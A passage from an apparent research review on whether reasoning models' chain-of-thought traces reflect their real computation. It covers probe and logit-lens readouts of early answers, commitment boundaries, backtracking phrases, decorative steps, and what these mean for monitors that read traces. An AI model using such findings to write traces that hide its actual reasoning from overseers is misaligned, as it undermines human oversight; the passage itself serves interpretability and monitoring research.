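| BBH Logical Deduction | ordering objects from clues | 72% (49–87%) | +8.0 |
| BBH Tracking Shuffled Objects | following swaps | 75% (51–90%) | +7.7 |
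| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 78% (70–81%) | −0.6 |

The three negative figures are compatible with no effect, so the test provides no evidence that these steps are padding on mathematics and hard science. Li and colleagues accept that cutting steps on such tasks may remove meaningful computation.

The second intervention, donor corruption, kept the whole trace but replaced the text of a confabulated step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The same replacement at a nearby step or a random one lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 2.1 points. This fairer comparison supports the claim that the model makes less use of confabulated steps, but the difference is under two points because replacing almost any single step did little harm. On PrOntoQA, however, corrupting a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

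The third intervention acts on the activations. If *d* is the direction that the output matrix associates with the answer's token, scaled to length one, direction ablation replaces an activation *h* with

*h* − α(*h* · *d*)*d*

With α = 1 this removes the direction, and with larger values it pushes the activation the opposite way. Li and colleagues tried values up to 10 and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. In the most affected case, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on ProsQA, 11 of 20 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On GPQA-Diamond the share was never above 10%. On a benchmark whose answers are invented words like "wumpus", high values of α sometimes reduced the output to repeated fragments of the answer, such as "ump". The result shows that the model uses this direction to produce its answer. But the direction comes from the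 matrix that writes the answer's token, so the model would use it even if the answer were settled only at the last moment.

#### What counts as a mismatch

A more basic problem is that the agreement score treats unfinished work as a discrepancy. A model might reach a probability of 0.4 for the correct answer at step 3, keep calculating, and state the answer at step 8 once the calculation confirms it. The score counts steps 3 to 7 as mismatches, although the text accurately presents the question as open. On a question with two possible answers, an undecided model would pass the threshold by giving each a probability of 0.5.

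The text search can also go wrong in the other direction, because an answer may appear in a trace long before the model gives it as its answer. In the chair problem, the correct answer is "A", and a literal search would find it in the second sentence, "A: 48 × 35 = 1,680". Something similar may be happening on MMLU-Pro, where the answer tends to appear in the text before the lens detects it. Boppana and colleagues found the opposite pattern on MMLU-Redux. The MMLU-Pro scores also fall into two groups, with four models around 90% and five between 13% and 25%, and neither model size nor reasoning training separates the groups.

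A high agreement score can also be misleading. Both tests check for the correct answer, so their results agree at every step when a model neither finds nor writes it. In a side experiment, Llama 3.1 8B got none of 40 GPQA-Diamond questions right, yet its agreement score on that benchmark is 78%.

These problems affect the claim that 58.0% of detections follow commitment. The definition of a confabulated step requires a flat probability, and a probability can be flat at 0.05 as well as at 0.95. Li and colleagues estimate that 85% of these steps occur in traces where the lens did not pass its threshold at least two steps before the text gave the answer. They present this as evidence that confabulation is separate from early commitment, but it also means that most of these steps come from traces without a clear early commitment.

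Li and colleagues offer several checks in reply. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed average agreement by less than 0.3 points. A tuned lens, which corrects each layer's format before decoding it, gave the same result as the logit lens on at least 99% of steps. Patchscopes, a method in which the model itself decodes an activation, agreed with the lens on about 75% of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the correct answer, so they conclude that the lens, if anything, detects it too rarely.

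The most relevant check directly examines 1,704 confabulated steps from 314 traces. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.85, and the leading answer never changed during these steps, so "after commitment" fairly describes this sample. But the sample is a small part of the roughly 100,000 confabulated steps in the study, and it is hard to reconcile with the 85% figure. The other checks show that the lens reads the answer's token reliably, but they don't test the text search or the treatment of unfinished work.

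#### Agreement and the benefit of reasoning

Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, Li and colleagues found that accuracy gains from reasoning tended to be larger where agreement was lower (a correlation of −0.42). If this pattern held generally, it would be a problem for monitoring, because the tasks where reasoning helps most would also be those where traces are least informative about when the model reaches its answer.

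Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, which is not statistically different from zero. Li and colleagues argue that ProsQA is the clearest instance of the trade-off and shouldn't be dismissed as an outlier. Models answered almost none of its questions correctly without a trace and more than 94% with one, yet the lens often detected the answer within the first step or two.

If a model can't answer without writing, it is odd that the answer is ready after the first step of a thirty-step trace. Perhaps the first step does most of the computation, or perhaps the lens is picking up a word that is prominent in the question and happens to be the answer. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so ProsQA only weakly supports a general trade-off.

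### Predicting an answer and deciding on one

Even a perfect readout of the eventual answer would not show whether the model has already settled on it. A probe trained on final answers learns to use anything that predicts them, including a first guess. In the chair problem, a model's first guess might be supplier A because delivery is free. If such guesses match the final answer nine times out of ten, a well-calibrated probe will assign A a 90% probability from the first token, even though the model may still switch to B if the arithmetic favours it.

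Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, measured how often models keep their first guesses by having them answer questions directly, then again after full reasoning. Qwen3-8B was wrong on 52% of MMLU-Pro questions at first, and it kept the same wrong answer after reasoning in only 26% of those cases. On MuSR, a set of puzzles in story form, it kept 62% of its wrong answers. So a first guess on MMLU-Pro usually doesn't settle the answer. A first guess on MuSR is closer to doing so, although a model can also keep an answer because it makes the same mistake again.

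Shen and Yao also recorded the model's answers at points in the middle of a trace where it was confident. In about 17% of examples, the model's final answer differed from one of these earlier answers, so its confidence did not mean the answer was settled.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, by Daniel Scalena and colleagues, tracks such temporary answers through the trace. They took traces from three models, kept only those on problems the model couldn't solve without reasoning, and forced an answer after every sentence. In many of the mathematics traces from a 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS, the model first gave one or more answers that it later abandoned, with an average probability of 0.69. Its confidence in the final answer usually rose abruptly, and the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence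 with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the boundary is real using the number-shifting method of Zhao and colleagues. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95% of runs. This is good evidence that the important work came before the boundary. But their conclusion that the later text has "little to no impact" is too strong, because 28% of the answers changed when they altered half of the later numbers.

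They also trained a probe to tell temporary answers from final ones. For the GPT-OSS model, it detected the boundary within two sentences in 92% of mathematics traces and fired too early in 6%. For a Gemma 4 model, the figures were 62% and 16%. Activations therefore contain some information about whether an answer will last, beyond the answer itself. A monitor could use this information, but the probe's training labels come from forced answering, in which the added phrase may push the model to settle sooner.

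Models that reason in activations instead of words can also find an answer without being committed to it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) concludes that in these models "early readability does not imply irreversible commitment".

#### The answer about to be written

A probe might also respond to the word the model is about to produce. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using an artificial puzzle in which no surface feature distinguishes the right candidate from the others. They recorded the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final answer. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, hardly better than the 19% expected by chance. A probe could predict the final answer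 well only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 86% one token before.

The models had their reasoning mode switched off for these puzzles. Han and colleagues got the opposite result on MMLU questions with reasoning switched on, using an attention probe over the whole text so far. For Qwen3-8B, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the next option to be mentioned beat its baseline by 23. The final answer could be read before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so the probe wasn't solving the questions itself.

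This supports the readings that Boppana and colleagues obtained on very similar questions. Han and colleagues did not find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter version of R1. A quarter of the way through the trace, a probe was right 29% of the time, against a baseline of 27%, but it could use only the last 64 tokens. They couldn't establish why the puzzles and the MMLU questions gave opposite results, because some of the probes failed to train in the experiments meant to isolate the cause.

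The logit lens is more exposed to the problem than an attention probe because it is designed to predict the next word. In one mathematics trace in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a step derives 16 as a lower bound, and the lens gives the answer "16" a probability of 0.00 after that step. The next step is "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability jumps to 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in cases like this the lens may be detecting the answer's token instead of knowledge of the solution.

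#### Changing the early state

If an early state is a decision, changing it should change the outcome. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. A linear probe predicted the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. When the choice was reversed, the model often justified the new choice in its trace.

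Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that probes could separate the possible answers well on most tasks before the trace began. Steering along the probe's direction changed far more answers than steering along an unrelated one. But steering may bias the choice of the final word directly, without altering any early belief, so the researchers take no position on whether it changed an answer the model had already committed to.

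Both results show that information available before the trace can shape the outcome, but not that the trace couldn't have changed it. A 7% reversal rate leaves a lot for later text to determine. The choice of readout also matters. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a tool that takes ordinary-language questions about a model's activations, and rewording a question could change the reading.

For the recall questions in MMLU-Redux, there is still strong evidence that the model settles on its answer early. Forced answering and the probe agree from the start, their predictions usually stay the same to the end, and stopping early reduces accuracy only slightly. A high reading in a single trace is weaker evidence, because a firm but revisable guess would also produce one.

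### What difficulty explains

Difficulty accounts for much of the pattern, as the working-memory argument predicts. Both large models had higher performativity rates on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond, and smaller models, which find the same questions harder, settled on an answer later. The argument also predicts Scalena and colleagues' finding that mathematics traces with temporary answers were more than twice as long as traces that went straight to the final one, as one would expect if the model were working through several possibilities.

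But the same GPQA-Diamond questions gave a rate of 0.012 for R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Part of the difference may be because GPT-OSS wrote shorter traces and its probe was less accurate on these questions. The questions were probably not easier for GPT-OSS, since the readouts did worse at the start of its traces than at the start of R1's.

Scalena and colleagues report that how early a model reaches its final answer depends more on the model's family than on the task. Their Gemma 4 model reached its answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model after 43% to 68%, on benchmarks that ranged from ordinary competition problems to much harder ones. These percentages depend partly on the length of the rest of the trace. If two models both need 300 tokens to find an answer, and one stops at 500 while the other keeps checking until 2,000, the answer appears 60% of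 the way through the first trace and 15% of the way through the second. A difference between families may therefore reflect how much each model writes after it has an answer, which depends more on training than on difficulty.

A benchmark's difficulty does not determine what happens on a particular question. On MMLU-Redux, the easier set, the probe for R1 was below 90% at some point in 307 of the 522 traces.

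## Backtracking and sudden realisations

The probe's confidence never fell below 90% in 215 of R1's traces on MMLU-Redux. If phrases such as "Wait" and "Oh, I see now" are only a borrowed style, R1 should write them about as often in these settled traces as in the other 307.

Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for three kinds of inflection point, treating each paragraph of a trace as a step. A backtrack corrects earlier reasoning ("No, that's wrong"), a realisation is a new insight that changes the direction ("I just realized"), and a reconsideration questions something the model wrote earlier ("Let me reconsider"). They told Gemini to mark only genuine changes of course, so a passing "hmm" shouldn't count.

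| Inflection points per step | R1, settled traces | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, settled traces | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Both models wrote inflection points about twice as often per step in traces where the probe was less sure. The largest ratio was for GPT-OSS's realisations, which were six times as common in those traces. But in the traces where the probe was more sure, only 2 in every 1,000 of GPT-OSS's steps were realisations, so a few labelling errors could change that ratio a lot.

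### What one inflection point reveals

Of R1's 522 traces, 215 (41%) are settled, so the prior odds that a trace is settled are 0.70 to 1. If all traces have the same number of steps, and a reader picks a step at random and finds an inflection point, the likelihood ratio is 0.020 / 0.045, or 0.44. This lowers the odds to 0.31 to 1, a probability of about 24%.

Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. But on this estimate, nearly one in four comes from a settled trace, in which the probe never wavered. The true share is probably lower, because settled traces are shorter. R1's overall rate of 0.038 inflection points per step implies that settled traces supplied about 28% of all steps, and so about 15% of all inflection points. This is still too many for "almost exclusively". The comparison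 also doesn't measure large shifts, since a trace in which the probe stays at 85% throughout still falls into the second group.

Question difficulty may explain part of the difference between the groups. Boppana and colleagues adjusted for the number of steps but not for difficulty, so an inflection point may just indicate a hard question. Ruling this out would require many traces of the same question. But the link with difficulty isn't simple, since *First Try Matters* (2025) found that models re-examined their first answer more often on easier problems, and that over 90% of these reflections confirmed it.

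An inflection point in a settled trace may still be genuine. The probe tracks only the four answer options, so a model could correct a date or a formula without changing the probe's prediction.

### Whether the words and the change coincide

In one of R1's traces, the probe's prediction does change at about the point where the model corrects itself in the text. The question asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The probe at first predicts option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence in B rises to 90% as the model goes through the options. At step 38, the model considers the differences between the two versions and corrects itself.

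Boppana and colleagues tested for this pattern across all their traces. They looked for inflection points in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's prediction, and for shifts in the ten steps after an inflection point. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one, which suggests that the model's answer changed before the text reflected it. But inflection points predicted later shifts weakly or not at all, and neither pattern appeared on GPQA-Diamond.

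The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret. On MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations followed a shift in 59% of cases and appeared in 35% of windows without one. On GPQA-Diamond, inflection points were less common after a shift. In their main text, Boppana and colleagues nevertheless say that GPT-OSS shows the opposite order, with inflection points before shifts, and suggest that writing the words may cause the shift. In the appendix, they report both orders on MMLU-Redux, depending on the length of the window and the size of the shift, and conclude that there is no consistent relationship at this scale.

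The test may be too coarse to find one. GPT-OSS writes 0.064 reconsiderations per step on MMLU-Redux, so if they were scattered at random, about half of all ten-step windows would contain at least one. The test also can't show the order of events within a paragraph. The attention probe also reads the activations for phrases like "No, that's wrong", so if its prediction shifts just after those words, it may be responding to what the model has written, and the model may have changed its answer earlier.

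### Returning to the same answer

Backtracking can be studied in a more controlled way just after the model has given an answer, when it could stop. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 traces from each of three 32-billion-parameter models (Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a Qwen model trained on R1's output). The questions came from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues marked every answer proposal, which is a sentence that arrives at an answer and after which the model could plausibly finish.

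In between 84% and 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average, depending on the model. A word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" directly followed at least half of the earlier proposals, but only about 2% of the final ones. On one competition problem, for example, Olmo 3 wrote that it thought the answer was 107, which was correct, then added that "since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller".

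Backtracking of this kind rarely changes the answer, so it could just be a habit. It could also depend on how confident the model is, which Cheng and colleagues tested by steering. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then subtracted the average activation for 100 low ratings from the average for 100 high ratings to get a confidence direction.

They added this direction to the activation at the last token of a proposal, or subtracted it, and measured how the probability of a backtracking word changed. For comparison, they built a commitment direction directly from the behaviour by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. They also measured how much each direction changed the confidence rating. For each direction, the table gives the effect of subtracting it, followed by the effect of adding it.

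| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Confidence rating, confidence direction | Confidence rating, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +36 / −22 points | +26 / −30 points | −3.5 / +1.2 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | +42 / −22 points | +40 / −24 points | −3.3 / +1.0 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Qwen trained on R1's output | +40 / −34 points | +43 / −38 points | −5.2 / +0.9 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

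The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction built for that purpose, even though Cheng and colleagues had derived it from ratings alone. The reverse did not hold. Between its two extremes, the commitment direction moved the rating only 9% to 28% as far as the confidence direction did. (The small increases in the rating partly reflect a ceiling, since many ratings were already close to 9.)

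This asymmetry rules out the simplest explanation, that both directions do the same thing, such as making the word "Wait" more or less likely, because the commitment direction should then have changed the ratings too. The two directions also decode to different words under the logit lens. For Olmo 3, the confidence direction decodes to words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The commitment direction decodes to connecting words such as "However" and to the start of the tag that ends the reasoning. A plausible interpretation is that the confidence direction affects an assessment of the answer, which then influences both the rating and whether the model keeps reasoning, while the commitment direction affects the choice of the next word more directly.

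Steering shows that a change in this assessment can cause backtracking, but not that it is the usual cause. Without steering, the rating was only weakly correlated with whether the model stopped (0.15, where the highest possible value was about 0.59). The activation's position along the confidence direction correlated more strongly with stopping in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64). That correlation was zero in the model trained on R1's output, though the activation's position did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models.

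Models also sometimes stop reasoning without being sure. Cheng and colleagues found traces that ended with the model remarking on how much time it had spent and settling for an answer. The end of backtracking is therefore weak evidence that the model has become confident.

Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with changes to the text. Rewording a proposal to sound confident had little effect on whether the next word was a backtracking word, while steering had a large effect. But adding a second, confident sentence after the proposal made the model more likely to finish reasoning within 128 tokens than steering did. The text a model has already written can therefore also affect whether it stops reasoning.

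When they kept steering throughout the rest of the trace, the model made an average of 4.2 fewer later proposals and the trace was 1,323 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. Steering the other way added 4.8 proposals and 2,511 tokens. Much of the backtracking after an answer is therefore unnecessary, even though it varies with something like confidence. Backtracking earlier in the trace may be more useful. When they steered Olmo 3 gently towards confidence from the first token, its accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. With 30 problems and four traces for each, that is a difference of only about six traces.

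### Whether changing course improves the answer

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million traces for "aha moments" that lead to better answers. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen and Llama models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and tested them regularly during training. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 competition problems, and Rush Hour, a puzzle where the player slides cars around a grid to let one out.

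They count a trace as containing a shift only if it has a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judges that the model then changed its method, dropped a candidate answer or resolved a contradiction. About 6.3% of traces meet both conditions. The labels are reasonable but imprecise. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, while pairs of annotators agreed only 70% of the time.

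On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of traces without one. Part of that gap arises because shifts are more common on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces of the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. On crossword clues, traces with a shift were more often correct, but the difference was not statistically significant after the same adjustment. Pooling all three tasks gives 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, which is misleading because about 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, a task the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

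Larger models show the same tendency on MATH-500. Accuracy was 28% with a shift and 66% without one for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 28% and 46% for the Llama model. R1 itself scored 20% and 54%, according to their tables, which put its shift rate at about 5%. (Their main text gives a rate of at most 0.25%.)

An 8-point gap between traces of the same problem still doesn't show that shifts do harm. A model is more likely to write "wait, that's a contradiction" after it has made a mistake, so traces with shifts could have worse results even if shifting helps. Resampling from the same partial trace, with and without the shift, would measure its effect directly. The models trained for the study also had at most 750 tokens for a mathematics problem, so a model that changed its method halfway through may have run out of tokens.

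#### Asking the model to reconsider

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let the model answer once, then ran it again with a sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

They attribute this gain to reconsidering under high entropy, when the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread. But the 8.41-point gain was measured across all traces. In a slightly larger set, the 20% of traces with the highest entropy gained 15.4 points and the rest gained 5.8. This contrast may exaggerate the role of entropy, because the high-entropy traces started from a lower accuracy (20% against 36%) and had more room to improve. Once they held the problem and the first result constant, entropy barely predicted whether the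 second attempt succeeded, though it did predict success in a follow-up on 500 problems with three different prompts.

The benefit also depends on the model and the task. The same prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.0 points but lowered the Llama model's by 4.2. For the smallest model, it added half a point on crossword clues and almost nothing on Rush Hour. Since the second run gave the model a fresh attempt, a gain doesn't show that a "Wait" in the middle of an ordinary trace would do the same.

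#### Newer and larger models

These results come mostly from models much weaker than today's. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) tests each of eleven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 400 rebus puzzles, which encode the answer in pictures, the arrangement of characters and similar-sounding words. Solvers often have to abandon their first reading of such a puzzle. Guo and colleagues divided the visible reasoning into stages and recorded the candidate answer, the clues in use and whether the clues fitted that answer.

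Every model was more accurate at the end of its trace than with its first candidate, by 0.6 to 11.4 points, so the revisions helped on balance. But depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the traces in which it pointed out a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also abandoned better interpretations they had already found, 60% of them in the case of Doubao 2.1 Pro.

Guo and colleagues then took traces in which two Qwen models identified a conflict while their current answer was wrong, and deleted the earlier reasoning but kept a standard summary of the clues and the conflict. Qwen 3.8 Max kept the wrong answer in 9% of cases without the earlier text and 48% with it, so the text before a "Wait" can keep a model on its old answer. Removing that text raised the rate of right answers only slightly, from 11% to 16%. Guo and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so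 their results don't show whether the identified conflicts matched any change in the activations.

### Early repairs and late bursts

A single backtrack is a weak predictor of whether a trace will succeed, but the position and spacing of several may be a better one. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) analysed 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning switched off, scored every line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it backtracks. Low scores indicate a minor recheck and high scores an abandoned approach. Two backtracks belong to the same burst if they start within 500 words of each other.

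With a threshold of 20 to 40, at least 93% of correct traces and nearly all wrong ones contained a backtrack, so the presence of one hardly distinguishes them. The position of a backtrack is more informative. In the last twentieth of traces on the 2024 problems, 21% to 25% of lines in wrong traces were backtracks, about five times the 4% to 5% in correct ones. Wrong traces also had more bursts of two or more backtracks, averaging 4.0 with a threshold of 50, compared with 1.2 in correct traces.

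Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that early, isolated repairs are compatible with success, while late clusters suggest failure. The evidence that repairs come earlier in successful traces is weaker than it looks. At the lower thresholds, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. But the median correct trace was about 5,800 words long and the median wrong one about 14,900, so the first backtrack typically came later in correct traces, relative to their length. The main comparisons also pool all problems, and hard problems probably produce both more wrong answers and more clusters.

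The same contrast appeared in eleven other model-dataset pairs. It was weakest on GPQA-Diamond, where wrong traces from Qwen3-8B averaged 1.05 bursts and correct ones 0.77 at the lower threshold. Each model scored its own traces and used the scale differently, so the sizes of these gaps aren't comparable across models.

Length alone may be enough for a monitor to predict wrong answers. Discarding every trace of more than 10,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 82.9%. A filter based on bursts reached 77.8% and discarded more traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi recommend bursts as a signal for stopping a trace early, before its length is known. But when they applied such a rule after 2,000 words, the traces it kept were correct 73.5% of the time, hardly better than with no filter, and after 5,000 words they were correct 68.2% of the time, which is worse. The rule clearly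 helped only at 12,000 words, where a simple limit on length did slightly better.

### Uncertainty without improvement

Boppana and colleagues treat inflection points as genuine, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call shifts in reasoning symptoms of unstable inference that seldom help. They can both be right, because a shift can reflect real uncertainty without resolving it.

Traces containing "Wait" can be less accurate than others even when writing the word doesn't harm the answer. In a hypothetical set of 200 traces, the model is unsure in 100 and gets 40% of them right, and is sure in the other 100 and gets 90% right. It writes "Wait" in 60 of the unsure traces and 20 of the sure ones, so the word is three times as common when the model is unsure and is evidence of doubt. If the word has no effect on the answer, traces containing it are correct 52.5% of the time and the others 73%. Even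 if writing "Wait" raised accuracy by 10 points in both groups, the traces containing it would still do worse, at 62.5%.

Cheng and colleagues' results fit this account. Lower confidence made their models backtrack more, but most traces never proposed a second answer. These results suggest that backtracking can reflect real uncertainty even though it usually doesn't lead to a different answer.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that shifts were more common in higher-entropy traces on crossword clues, but less common in them on MATH-500. The MATH-500 result doesn't fit easily with the idea that shifts reflect doubt. However, entropy measures how many ways the model might continue its sentence, and there may be many ways to phrase the next step even when the answer is not in doubt. The probe measures doubt about the answer, so one measure can rise while the other falls.

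The studies also differ in what they count as backtracking. *The Value Axis* (2026), which looks for an internal signal of whether a model is on the right track, classifies a trace as backtracking if it contains any of thirteen phrases.

| Source | What counts | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | a step that a second model labels a genuine change of course | 3.8% of R1's steps on MMLU-Redux |
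| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | a cue phrase and a real change of method or candidate | 6.3% of traces |
| *The Value Axis* | any of thirteen phrases, such as "Hmm" or "Actually" | 35% of traces on AIME problems |
| Cheng and colleagues | a backtracking word directly after an answer | at least half of proposals before the last |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | a line with a backtracking score of at least 20 to 40 | 93% or more of traces on AIME problems |

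The models and tasks also differ, so the definitions explain only part of the spread. Still, a monitor that searches for the word "Wait" will mostly find passages that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's strict definition excludes. In one test on MATH-500, a search for cue phrases flagged four times as many traces as GPT-4o did.

### Reversals without any text

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. Its developers trained it to produce output after varying numbers of passes, so its final layers can turn the activations into an answer after any pass. Reading its intermediate answers this way is more direct than using a logit lens on an ordinary model.

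Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 questions with four options and recorded the probability of each option over 30 passes. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three consecutive passes, then a different one later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked how biologists classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with the 33% expected if all three wrong options were equally likely.

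Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in cases without one, the opposite of what d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found for written shifts. But only 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer, and the questions with reversals may have differed from the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the model settled on an answer sooner, which suggests that it searches longer when the alternatives are close.

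An ordinary reasoning model can't loop through its layers in this way, but it could still switch answers from one token to the next while the text continues with a calculation. Boppana and colleagues' figures for GPT-OSS suggest that this happens. On MMLU-Redux, 41% of the large shifts in the probe's prediction were not followed by a reconsideration within ten steps. Some of these shifts may be noise in the probe, and the model may have marked others earlier in the text or with a different kind of inflection point. But we can't infer from the absence of a "Wait" that the model held the same answer throughout.

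## Calculations, plans and self-checks

Most sentences in a trace set out a plan, work through a calculation, restate a result or check it. They look like the work that produced the answer. One way to test whether they are is to alter or remove a step and see whether the answer changes.

### How many steps the answer depends on

The True-Thinking Score averages a step's effect in two settings, one with the earlier steps intact and one with them altered. Suppose the model ends the chair trace with the check "1,698 − 1,680 = 18", and altering this check lowers the probability of supplier A from 0.990 to 0.988 when the earlier steps are intact and from 0.700 to 0.694 when they are altered. The score is then 0.004, below the limit of 0.005, so the check counts as decorative.

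Zhao and colleagues scored every sentence in traces on MATH, a set of competition problems. Decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, and about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps.

Many of the remaining steps also have little effect. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output, steps scored about 0.03 on average on AIME problems, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. High and low scores alternate throughout a trace, though later steps tend to score higher.

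Most of the decorative steps are calculations, but calculations are probably also the most common kind of step in a mathematics trace, so a calculation may be no more likely than other steps to be decorative. Checks, restatements and definitions of variables can be decorative too.

The score can miss steps that matter because Zhao and colleagues shift each number by at most 3. In the chair problem, changing "which makes 1,698" to "which makes 1,701" leaves A cheaper, so the line could score close to zero, even though changing the total to 1,598 reverses the answer. This is less of a problem on MATH, where most answers are exact values.

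One of their examples has a different flaw. A Nemotron model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the check changes the answer's probability by less than a hundred-billionth in both settings. But "cot *x*" contains no numbers, so it remains in the earlier steps even after every number in those steps has changed, and the model can copy it from there.

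*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a step as necessary only if removing it changes the answer. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary on film-review and school-mathematics questions. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and 24% on the sixth, a set of medical questions.

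The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but its low-scoring group includes GPT-OSS, which is also a reasoning model. Question difficulty doesn't explain the gap either, since o4-mini shouldn't need several written steps to judge a film review. o4-mini may follow whatever text it receives more literally than the other models do, even when a step is missing.

### Removing half the steps

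If low-scoring steps contribute nothing, deleting them should not lower a model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and gave the model the rest. It kept most of its accuracy. Deleting high-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly.

This shows that a model can state the answer from only part of a finished trace, but not that it could have written the useful steps without the others. Later steps tend to score higher, so the shortened trace is likely to keep the conclusion and the lines just before it. A model given "which makes 1,698, so A is cheaper by £18" can state the answer without the earlier steps.

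A second experiment avoids this problem because the model writes the shorter traces itself. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488. (They call this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remained.) On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. At least a third of the original text on MATH was therefore unnecessary, both for reaching the answer and for generating the rest of the trace.

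### Calculations and plans

The True-Thinking Score is poorly suited to plans, which usually contain no numbers to alter. Zhao and colleagues delete such steps instead, but they still make the model answer before it can carry out the plan.

Bogdan and colleagues compared forced answering with resampling on the same traces. Calculations changed the answer most under forced answering, but under resampling, plans and "uncertainty management" (which includes backtracking) had larger effects than calculations or recalled facts.

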